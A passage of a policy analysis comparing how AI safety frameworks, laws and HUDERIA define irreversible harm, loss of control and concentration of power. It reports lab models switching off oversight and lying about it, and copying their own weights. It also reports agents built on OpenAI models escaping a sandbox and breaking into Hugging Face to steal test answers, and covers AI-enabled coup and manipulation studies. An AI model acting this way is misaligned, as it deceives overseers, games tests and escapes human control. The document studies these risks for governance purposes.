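They give equal space to the benefits. People can adapt open-weight models to minority languages or medical note-taking, run them without sending sensitive data to another company, and look for faults that the developer missed. The irreversibility of release also protects some of these benefits. A clinic that relies on a downloaded model can keep using it even if the developer changes its prices or closes the service.

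### When control is beyond regaining

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". This resembles the definition of irreversible harm used in this reference report, which also includes harm that could be reversed only at extraordinary cost. The Safety Report's summary uses a looser phrase, "with no clear path to regaining control".

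The two wordings can give different answers. Suppose a model copies itself to rented servers on Monday, and on Tuesday nobody knows how to remove it. On Thursday the hosting company finds the accounts and closes them in an hour. The situation on Tuesday counts as a loss of control under the looser wording but not under the stricter one, because regaining control turned out to be easy.

Most of the evidence concerns whether a model could escape control in the first place. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. Models still failed at important steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems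 lacked the capabilities to escape control, and reported that experts disagree widely about how likely this is in future.

That conclusion predates the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which would meet the definition only if regaining control of OpenAI's model had been extremely costly.

None of these experiments shows that people could not regain control, which is the part of the definition that makes the harm irreversible. The only support for that part is the argument that a system able to copy itself, hide and resist countermeasures would be very hard to remove. Experimenters could test it more directly by letting a model spread through a simulated network and measuring how long defenders take to find every copy.

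According to Bengio and colleagues, a loss of control requires an AI system that has the necessary capabilities, tends to use them harmfully, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity. The setting is probably the easiest of the three to reverse, since a company can revoke a model's access to the company's cloud accounts in minutes. The company can no longer reverse the setting this way once copies of the model exist elsewhere.

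The International AI Safety Report's chapter on loss of control leaves out most "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer direct important functions. The report covers part of this subject under human autonomy, but does not consider there whether anyone could regain control.

### Jobs and skills

The International AI Safety Report doesn't use "irreversible" or "permanent" in its discussion of labour and autonomy, which fits the state of the evidence. In one clinical study the report cites, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without help was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI. If that ability recovers after a few weeks of unassisted practice, the loss is a minor drawback of a useful tool. If it doesn't, hospitals may lose a skill they need whenever the system fails. Little research has followed users long enough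 to tell which outcome is more common, and Bengio and colleagues want policymakers to distinguish temporary disruption from longer-term effects.

On employment, the International AI Safety Report draws on earlier waves of automation, which caused significant hardship for displaced workers but preceded strong gains in real wages for many workers. Whether such a change is reversible depends on who is considered, since a labour market can recover in fifteen years but a translator who loses her work at 55 may never regain her income. Some economists expect much lower wages and employment if AI comes to outperform people at nearly all tasks. The report includes that view alongside more modest forecasts and does not address whether such a fall would be permanent.

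### What changed after the first edition

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) appeared in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts. It followed an interim version from May 2024 and added a discussion of open-weight models, the subject to which "irreversible" now applies most clearly.

| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Section on malfunctions | Section on malfunctions |
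| Open-weight models | In the chapter on risks | In the chapter on risk management |
| Labour market | Section on systemic risks | Section on systemic risks |
| Human autonomy | No section of its own | Section on systemic risks |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Section on systemic risks | No section of its own; reliance on a few models appears among the challenges of managing risk |
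| Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment | Sections of their own | Outside the narrower scope |

The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risks" to mean risks from the widespread use of AI across society, which differs from the term's meaning in the EU AI Act. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to focus on "emerging" risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they intend it to complement the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The choice is reasonable, but it removed the section most relevant to entrenchment. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that the 2026 edition reviews concentration of power, but no section has that title.

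When many sectors depend on a few models, a fault in one model can spread to healthcare, finance and education at the same time. But a company that hosts the model can also repair it for everyone at once. If clinics and banks each ran their own copy of an open-weight model, they would depend less on one company, but some would probably never install the repair.

### Words that cost nothing

The International AI Safety Report has no legal force, so it can call every open-weight release irreversible, including that of a small model that translates menus. If a statute required a full safety case for every "irreversible" release, that model would need one too. The report accepts that the benefits of release may outweigh the risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Legislators would have to turn that qualification into a capability threshold, and most of the disagreement would begin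 with setting it.

Because these texts don't set a test for which harms to include, they can also discuss harms that companies leave out. For example, they note that developers' safety frameworks give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and to intimate images made without consent.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Giving the word "irreversible" legal force could help policymakers distinguish between these two mistakes. With open weights, the second is harder to correct, because a government that delays a release can allow it later, but one that allows it can't undo it. The difference shrinks if the rule itself is hard to remove, and major laws typically take years to write, negotiate and put into effect.

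The International AI Safety Report is easier to link to actual rules through the people who worked on it than through its wording. Bengio helped write the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which appeared between the report's two editions and lists difficulty of reversal among the features of systemic risk. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, who worked on the 2026 edition, also helped write the report that California's legislators relied on. This overlap doesn't prove that anyone borrowed a phrase, and the legislators left out the word "irreversible".

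The code defines loss of control more broadly than the 2026 edition does, because its definition applies whether or not people could later regain control. The broader definition suits the code because a duty has to begin before control is permanently lost, whereas scientists can reserve the term for extreme scenarios. Meta's April 2026 definition is closer to the scientists' wording, though there is no evidence that Meta took it from them.

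Governments influenced the companies more directly at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 developers voluntarily promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. The companies then chose their own definitions and thresholds, so tests such as "instantaneous or irremediable" differ between developers.

### HUDERIA: reversibility as effort

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has gone further in explaining how to judge reversibility. It drew up a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, and a method for assessing AI systems that governments and companies can use alongside it. The method, set out in the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), follows the convention and the UN's guidance for business in treating severity as a combination of scale, scope and reversibility. Assessors then consider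 probability separately.

HUDERIA has no legal force, and parties to the convention may use other methods that meet its requirements. HUDERIA has four parts. Assessors first examine the system's context and decide whether the system needs closer study. They then consult the people it may affect, assess each possible harm, and plan how to prevent or repair it.

Reversibility means how far those affected could return to a situation "similar or equivalent" to the one they were in before. The Council of Europe notes that some assessors call this "remediability". This definition therefore merges two ideas that the first section kept apart. Under it, the loss of a house to fire would count as largely reversible if an insurer paid for an equivalent one.

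Under HUDERIA, assessors must also consider how much effort restoration would take and who would need it. People may need different amounts of help depending on their age, their position in society and the circumstances of the harm, so the same mistake can be easy to reverse for one person and nearly impossible for another. None of the developers' frameworks includes this point, and OpenAI's and Meta's treat a harm as either remediable or not.

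The Council of Europe gives no grades for reversibility, although it illustrates four sizes of affected population, from small to very large. The grades below are therefore invented, but the case comes from HUDERIA's examples. A regional education authority uses AI to predict which pupils will fail, and redirects some of them to vocational courses. Suppose it wrongly redirects 600 pupils aged 14.

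| When the school finds the mistake | What would restore the pupil | Grade (4 is hardest to reverse) |
|---|---|---|
| After a month | A return to the old class and some catching up | 1 |
| After a year | Extra teaching, or repeating the year | 2 |
| After three years | Several years of study with younger pupils | 3 |
| When the pupil is 30 | Adult education could still provide the qualification, but not the lost years of a career | 4 |

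A pupil whose parents can pay for a tutor might deserve a 2 after one year, and a pupil in foster care a 3. The table also shows why the Council of Europe tells assessors deciding what to deal with first to consider whether delay would make a harm less reversible. Discovering the mistake sooner would spare the pupil a great deal of harm with little burden on the school.

Combining the grades is harder. The 600 pupils whose mistake is discovered at 30 might score 3 for scale, 1 for scope because the group is small, and 4 for reversibility. A fault in a national digital identity platform, another of HUDERIA's examples, could shut 50 million people out of their benefits for a day. That might score 2 for scale, 4 for scope and 2 for reversibility, since the state can pay the money later but can't undo every missed meal or late fee.

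- Adding the grades gives a tie: 3 + 1 + 4 = 8 for the pupils and 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 for the platform.
- Multiplying them puts the platform first, with 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 against 3 × 1 × 4 = 12.
- A rule that any harm with a 4 for reversibility comes first favours the pupils.

The Council of Europe allows all three approaches. It suggests that assessors consider grave effects on a few people, which multiplying the grades tends to hide. It also treats a harm's duration as part of its scope, so permanence can count twice. If the pupils' scope grade rises to 2 because the effects last for decades, the pupils rank first whether the grades are added (9 against 8) or multiplied (24 against 16). An assessor who wanted a particular answer could probably find a defensible method that produced it.

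That flexibility is less of a weakness in a planning tool than in a legal test, because the tool's main benefit is that someone has to write down how a pupil would return to her earlier position. HUDERIA also ranks the possible responses to harm. Assessors should first try to avoid it, then reduce it, then restore the people affected. They should rely on compensation only when the other measures are neither possible nor effective.

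For democracy and the rule of law, the Council of Europe suggests that assessors consider effects that are wide in scope and "long-lasting" for institutions and society. Assessors need not count deaths or financial losses, so they could give weight to a lasting loss of free elections, which would not in itself meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

HUDERIA works best for a system with a known purpose, such as the education authority's. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list everyone the model might affect. HUDERIA also relies on regular review until the system is retired. An authority can switch off its profiling tool after a bad review, but a developer can't withdraw model weights after publishing them.

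## Whether the definitions cover the spread of dangerous models and lasting concentrations of power

A definition of severe harm that works well for deaths may not work for stolen weights, or for a government that nobody can remove. Three invented cases show how far each text reaches:

- The outbreak: a small group uses a model's advice to make a pathogen and releases it once. Over three months, 4,000 people die.
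- The theft: thieves copy the weights of a model that could give novices the same advice, and post them on a public site. Six months later thousands of people have copies, but nobody has used one to hurt anyone.
- The takeover: over six years a governing party uses AI to watch its opponents and to replace officials and soldiers who might refuse its orders. In the end no election or court can remove it, though it has killed nobody. In a second version, the leaders of an AI company make themselves just as hard to remove.

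### The three cases under each text

| Text | Outbreak | Theft | Takeover | Does reversibility matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's framework, 2026 | Yes: chemical and biological outcomes | Partly: the spread of weapons skills to novices is a listed outcome, but the theft is not | No: loss of control concerns AI systems, not rulers | Yes, as a condition of coverage, though "instantaneous" is enough |
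| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes: Tracked Category for biological and chemical weapons | Not as a severe harm, because it involves no deaths, grave injuries or dollar losses | No, for the same reason | Yes, as with Meta |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes: more than 50 deaths in a single incident | Not as a severe harm in itself | Only if the party relies on manipulating voters | No |
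| Anthropic's policy | Yes: thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | As a route to catastrophe, through security recommendations | Government: no. Company: partly, through safeguards against insiders, including the chief executive | Only for sabotage by misaligned systems |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Yes: Critical Capability Level for weapons | As a route to harm, through recommended security levels | Only if manipulation is the means | Not by name, though long-lasting consequences help to set one security level |
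| EU AI Act | Yes: systemic risk to public health | Possibly a systemic risk, but probably not a serious incident until harm follows | Yes, as a risk to fundamental rights, if specific to the most capable models | Not in the definition of systemic risk |
| EU code of practice | Yes: specified risk | Yes: reportable within five days, and a source of risk | Possibly: "concentration of power" is an example to draw on | Yes, as one of six contributing features |
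| California, New York and Illinois | Yes: more than 50 deaths and expert-level help with a weapon | Not reportable until someone is hurt | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Discussed, with no test to pass | Discussed: nobody can recall public weights | No section of its own | Yes, as a description without legal force |
| HUDERIA | Only if assessors foresee the misuse | Only through the people whom the copies might harm | Yes: "long-lasting" effects on democracy | Yes, as one part of severity |

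The outbreak meets almost all of the definitions because of its death toll. Only the criterion that Meta and OpenAI use, which requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, might exclude it. An outbreak takes weeks to grow, so its harm is not strictly instantaneous, and it might not be irremediable if a country had a good vaccine in stock. This makes little difference in practice, because both companies assessed biological weapons in advance and included them.

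The texts differ more on the theft of model weights and the takeover. Only the code of practice has a duty that clearly begins when the weights leave the developer's control. The definitions cover the takeover only where they treat damage to rights or democracy as harm in itself.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and one that was not. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but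 had not affected other customers' models or data. The damage was therefore small and mostly repairable.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the event with the definition of a critical safety incident that the three US states share. Three of its four grounds require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth covers deception and has three conditions, all of which an event must meet:

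- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents may have done so by trying to pass the test with stolen answers, or they may simply have used every means they had.
- It must do so outside a test designed to elicit deception. KQED reads the law as excluding the evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met, since the test measured hacking. Their reading fits the wording better.
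- The deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the break-in injured nobody and caused limited financial harm.

California's officials reached the same conclusion. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. New York's act was not yet in force. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in.

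Arnold and Llerena also point out that the deception ground is circular, because officials often need detailed information to decide whether a model deceived its developer or showed a greater risk, and a report is supposed to provide that information.

The break-in hardly fits the EU AI Act's list of serious incidents, since any disruption was temporary and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. The code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches fits better, but lawyers disagree about whether the reporting duty applied at all. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably did not, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the event was reportable but that future ones may not be. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*,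 a Commission official believes the Act can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, which strengthens the case for a duty, although OpenAI says the unreleased model was chiefly responsible.

OpenAI told the Commission about the break-in privately before it became public, according to Commission officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This does not seem to have been a formal incident report, because The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a later filing, about a different event, as the first since the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents OpenAI had volunteered insufficient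 and sent the company a request for information. OpenAI said it had also contacted law enforcement. It disclosed the event widely, but there is no public evidence that any reporting trigger required it to.

### Losing power without a disaster

Thresholds set in deaths or dollars need an event to apply to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any such event. The paper's premise is that these institutions serve people partly because they need people. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If AI systems come to do most of the work and the fighting, the state will need its citizens less.

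Each step can make sense to whoever takes it, since a firm that automates a department can undercut one that doesn't. But people who have lost their jobs and bargaining power find it harder to demand a change of course. Kulveit and colleagues write that this could happen "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities". There may be no specific day when the loss becomes permanent.

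*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar process, in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. A rule about physical loss would apply to that catastrophe, but by then society would have lost much of its ability to contain it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, or if voters tax automated firms and share out the proceeds, the process could stop well before anything becomes permanent. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think people can navigate the risk.

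*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) concerns people who deliberately use AI to seize power. The paper starts from the fact that even dictators rely on others. A president who orders 5,000 riot police to clear a parliament needs most of them to obey, but if AI systems control the vehicles and drones, the president needs only a few technicians. The paper identifies three risk factors: AI workers loyal only to an institution's leaders, hidden loyalties built into a system during development, and a few people's exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

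In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson described three routes to power. Leaders could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own, or an elected government could use AI to dismantle the checks on it. The hypothetical takeover follows the third route. A military coup could well kill more than 50 people, but it would still generally fall outside the US state laws if officers directed the AI systems throughout, because those laws mainly cover violence that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

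Whether these harms are the hardest to undo depends on the mechanism. The outbreak's 4,000 deaths cannot be reversed, whereas many dictatorships have fallen. The argument that an AI-backed regime would last is that it would no longer need anyone's cooperation, but no such regime has been observed yet. A society can still change its laws and prepare for the next outbreak, but after a successful takeover it may be unable to correct any later mistake, so one entrenched government could make many other harms permanent.

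### Why drafters might leave these harms out

One reason for leaving these harms out of the definitions is that nobody can set a measurable threshold for them. This is largely true of gradual disempowerment. Suppose that 60 models from 20 developers each displace 1% of a country's workers. Together they displace 60%, but no assessment of a single model would show more than 1%. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* therefore concludes that much of the management of this risk must happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Tax and labour policy are better suited to managing it than a developer's safety framework.

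The measurement problem is less serious for coups, because a developer can check each of the three risk factors. Evaluators can ask a model to help an official hide illegal surveillance of judges and record how often it refuses. Auditors can practise finding a hidden loyalty that colleagues have planted in a test model. A company can count the people who have access to its strongest system and publish the rules for granting access. These checks don't give the probability of a coup, but Meta already uses similar indirect measures for loss of control, and nobody has a precise probability for a biological attack either.

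Defenders of narrow definitions can also argue that other laws deal with abuses of power. Staging a coup is already a crime, and the Hugging Face case shows that general law can sometimes fill a gap in AI law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

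A lawsuit like this is a reasonable response when a company abuses its position in a working democracy, though this one came four months after the event. It would not help against the takeover once the party controls the prosecutors and judges. Laws against coups have also worked partly because soldiers and clerks refused illegal orders, and Davidson and colleagues worry that AI systems might not refuse.

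The remaining objection is that a wide definition weakens enforcement, and there is some evidence for this. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the claim and has called the wording of its own framework ambiguous. If a phrase as loose as "concentration of power" could lead to fines, companies would probably contest it for years. A researcher quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) also warned that heavy rules may discourage candour, leaving both government and industry less informed.

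But a wide definition can still be clear, as it would be in a duty to report every theft of a frontier model's weights. Narrow wording did not give OpenAI much certainty either, since Bonta turned to public nuisance, which is much vaguer than anything in SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that light duties, such as filing a short report, could cover a wide range of events, while more onerous disclosures could apply to a narrower range. Applied to entrenchment, this approach would require developers to explain who can use their strongest models and how they check them for hidden loyalties, but not to withhold a model because of a political forecast. That answers most of the objection, which is stronger against bans than against reports.

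### Is the spread of a model a harm in itself?

Six months after the theft, nobody could identify a person whose health or finances had suffered from it. On one view, the theft is therefore only a possible cause of harm, and anyone who counts it separately will count the same deaths twice. Suppose the published weights add a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 4,000 people, which is 40 expected deaths a year (0.01 × 4,000). A regulator who recorded 40 deaths against the theft every year, and then another 4,000 after an attack, would overstate the damage.

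On the other view, people lose something as soon as the copies spread. Until then, the developer could have withdrawn the model if it proved dangerous. In the worked example of a release, that ability was worth 4.5 units before anyone knew how the release would turn out. The law already recognises losses of this kind. California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches, according to KQED, and a company can't wait to see whether the thief empties a customer's bank account before doing so.

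The spread of model weights is better understood as a cause of harm than as a harm in itself, and its seriousness depends on what people could do with the model. A view that counts every spread of weights as a harm goes too far, since nobody is harmed when a developer publishes a small model that translates menus.

A reporting duty need not wait for an injury. In the hypothetical theft, a report on the first day would have given governments six months to tighten checks on orders for dangerous materials and stock up on treatments. It might also have allowed the police to reach the thieves before they posted the weights. Arnold and Llerena also think developers should have to report model theft even when it has caused no harm. A rule can make diffusion alone a trigger for reporting without settling whether diffusion is itself a harm.

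The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to UVA Darden. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do this to other people's copies. Unless legislators exempt open-weight models, this requirement could amount to a ban on publishing the most powerful ones.

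### The case for open release

Defenders of open release can argue that publishing model weights protects against entrenched power because nobody can recall them. If a few companies or governments hold the strongest models, they have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues list as a risk factor. Publishing the weights would end that exclusivity, and a later government couldn't restore it by ordering a company to close the accounts of the government's opponents.

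Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have made a related argument. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes their belief that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". They compare AI with cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. But broad access does not require open weights, and OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers.

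The comparison with cars works best for harm that people can repair. Altman and Pachocki want society to be able to "rapidly recover" from disruptions caused by AI. That is a sensible aim for ransomware or fraud, but it does not help people who die in an outbreak. A carmaker can also recall a faulty car, whereas a developer may be unable to recall a dangerous model once copies have spread.

Open release also gives more power to people who are already powerful. In the takeover, the governing party could download an open-weight model as easily as its opponents could, and its police files and computing power would let it use the model more effectively. If the party depended on a hosted model instead, the developer could close the ministry's account in the second year. Publishing weights therefore protects people better against a company with a monopoly than against a government that already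 controls the police.

Another argument for openness is that one more release makes little difference. Wiener, who supports regulating AI, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because many models are already free to download. This argument is persuasive for a model no stronger than those already available, but it hardly applies to the first model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

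Davidson and colleagues recommend a middle course in which AI projects share their strongest systems with several stakeholders and governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Courts, auditors and opposition parties could then have access through user accounts. Whoever runs the accounts can also close them, so the arrangement protects people least when the developer itself is trying to take power. This weakness is a strong reason to publish the weights of a model that is good at auditing public finances and useless for making weapons. If a model could help start an outbreak, the same weakness is instead a reason to require several independent providers, each of which can withdraw its own model.

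## How the wording decides which capabilities are tested

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (or model card) that describes what the model can do and which risks the company tested for. If a framework's wording decides which capabilities are tested, the tests reported in these cards should change when the wording does. Persuasion is the best case to check because two companies changed their wording in opposite directions in 2025. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September.

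Even if the tests changed when the wording did, the wording may not have caused the change. A company that has lost interest in a risk may remove it from its framework and its test schedule at the same time.

### Persuasion on OpenAI's cards

In the 2023 beta of its framework, OpenAI planned evaluations in "several Tracked Risk Categories", including persuasion. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion, and then released it.

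OpenAI released its next major models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025, the same month as version 2 of the framework. Coggins and colleagues list thirteen topics from the models' system card that OpenAI evaluated outside its Tracked Categories. They include hallucinations, fairness, jailbreaks, deception and autonomous capabilities, but not persuasion. Neither autonomy nor persuasion was still a separate Tracked Category, but OpenAI had moved autonomous replication to its Research Categories and kept testing for autonomy, whereas it had removed persuasion altogether.

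This is weak evidence, since Coggins and colleagues give the thirteen topics as examples, not a complete list. The new wording is also unlikely to have caused the change, because OpenAI must have planned the tests for o3 before it published version 2. An earlier decision about persuasion probably shaped both documents.

Coggins and colleagues also argue that by deleting the "low" and "medium" ratings, OpenAI now encourages the release of models with medium capabilities for severe harm. But OpenAI had already released o1 with a medium rating, so the permission wasn't new. The change mainly removes information, because the o1 card showed that the model had some persuasive ability that OpenAI thought worth grading, and version 2 has no grade below High.

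By 2026 the difference between the two areas had grown. In its Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with California and EU law, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It doesn't yet do so for manipulation, where it is "still in the early stages of developing an approach". OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, but it can't take that precaution for manipulation, which has no tier or threshold.

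### Counting what the framework requires

Coggins and colleagues asked which AI risks the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to evaluate. They used affordance theory, which studies how objects make actions easy, difficult or impossible for the people who use them. In the theory's terms, a "keep off the grass" sign "discourages" walking on a lawn, while a locked fence "refuses" it. Coggins and colleagues graded the framework's effect on each action in the same way, from "allows" (the weakest grade) through "requests", "encourages" and "discourages" to "demands" and "refuses" (the strongest).

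They compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 subdomains.

| Grade | Subdomains | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Demands evaluation | 0 | |
| Requests some evaluation | 3 | Cyberattacks and weapons; dangerous capabilities; governance failure |
| Requests some research | 3 | AI pursuing its own goals; lack of capability or robustness; competition between developers |
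| Only allows evaluation | 18 | Surveillance and influence at scale; fraud and targeted manipulation; loss of human agency; centralisation of power |

The count of three in 24 depends partly on how the Repository draws its subdomains. It puts cyberattacks and weapons in one subdomain, although OpenAI tracks them separately, and self-improvement counts towards two. If the Repository split cyberattacks from weapons, the count would be four in 25. Some of the grading is also debatable. For example, Coggins and colleagues count OpenAI's rule on relaxing its safeguards after a rival's release as a request for research into competition, although they think OpenAI's purpose is to tolerate more risk.

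The finding that the framework "demands" nothing is less significant than it sounds. Coggins and colleagues give two reasons for it. The first, that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", is true of every voluntary policy. The second is specific to OpenAI, whose chief executive decides how much money the tests get, appoints the advisory group that reviews the results, and may act without the group's participation.

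A policy text is also a poor guide to what a company tests beyond it. On a rough mapping, the thirteen topics from the o3 card overlap with at least five of the 18 subdomains that the framework allows but does not require OpenAI to evaluate: false information, discrimination, toxic content, privacy and security flaws. The framework is a better guide to which results can delay a release, because OpenAI sets capability thresholds only for its Tracked Categories.

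Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single framework and three decision-making bodies, and that they didn't systematically examine how the framework interacts with regulation. That interaction matters more now than when they published the analysis in September 2025, because California's law has since made a large developer's published framework enforceable. However, the document OpenAI designates for that purpose is the newer governance framework, which they did not analyse.

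### Google DeepMind before and after its threshold

The AI Agent Index, a database hosted by MIT, records tests of cyberattack skills, autonomy and deceptive alignment for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out before Google DeepMind (2025) added a Critical Capability Level for manipulation in September 2025. A company representative told Axios that Google had built a new set of evaluations for this level that included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

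Google published the results in November 2025 in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*. Google had recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a particular position and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Google measured each person's opinion before and after, and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

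Google also measured how often the model tried to manipulate people. It counted the manipulative cues in the model's replies, both in transcripts from the human study and in simulated conversations where another chatbot played a user who had to make a decision.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both changed people's minds more than the flashcards did on most measures, with no significant difference between the two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already public, but Google reported its result only after setting a threshold for this capability. Google had tested both generations of model for automated AI research, which had a threshold throughout. This contrast is the clearest sign that a named threshold affects what a developer measures and publishes.

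The wording of Google's manipulation threshold also affected which test result counted most. Google defined the threshold by a model's ability to change beliefs and behaviour in ways that lead to severe harm, so it relied mainly on the study of whether manipulation worked. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, even when Google had only asked it to help the user reach a decision. It would have scored worse than the earlier model under a threshold based on how often a model tries to manipulate people.

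The distinction matters in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google, 2026) because the paper counts an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm even if it fails, and any resulting change in belief as a second harm. The Google team ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, exchanged at least five messages with the model, and rated their opinion again. In one version, the team gave the model a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone, but did not instruct it to use manipulative cues.

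How often the model tried to manipulate people didn't consistently predict whether it succeeded, and results differed between countries and topics. The model was least effective on health, where it was tested on influencing people's choice of dietary supplements (King 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). A company that tested only one topic in one country could therefore easily miss a problem elsewhere.

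Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) puts the largest odds ratio for belief change at 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20 of every 100 people who read the flashcards changed their view, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 3.6 would raise the odds to 0.9, or about 47 people in every 100. Google judged this seemingly large effect to be below its alert threshold, but the model card doesn't explain how large an effect would reach it.

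In August 2026, Google again found a model's manipulative ability below the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) warns that tests may fail to draw out a model's full abilities and that attackers could operate at a larger scale. The following month, Google reported no new manipulation result for the next version. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) explains that Google relied on the earlier findings because it saw no material increase in the relevant abilities.

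### What an ethical study can't measure

Google's threshold concerns severe harm, but the studies measure donations, petitions and supplements. Akbulut and colleagues say this is because causing participants real harm would be unethical. They treat small effects as a warning sign because small harms to individuals may add up across a society. A campaign that reached two million voters and changed one vote in a hundred would shift 20,000 votes, which can decide a close election. But we can only guess whether people would change their vote as readily as they sign a petition.

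The same ethical duty makes it hard to study whether the harm lasts. Participants gave their final opinion soon after the conversation, and the session ended with a video, an explanatory text and a compulsory quiz. This debriefing is presumably meant to correct false impressions, so a good one would remove the effect that a study of permanence needs to track. Researchers could follow up with people who heard only honest arguments, but that would show only how long ordinary persuasion lasts. Evidence of how long the effects of manipulation last would have to come from real campaigns.

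This limit matters for the "irremediable" criterion because the best available evaluation of manipulation shows that a model can change people's minds within a conversation, but not whether anyone can change them back.

### The code's signatories, and Meta

Signatories to the EU's code of practice must always assess four risks, including manipulation, so the code offers another way to look for the effect of wording.

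| Developer | Position on the EU code | How it treats manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Exploratory threshold since September 2025; studies with human participants |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Separate assessment on a 2026 system card |
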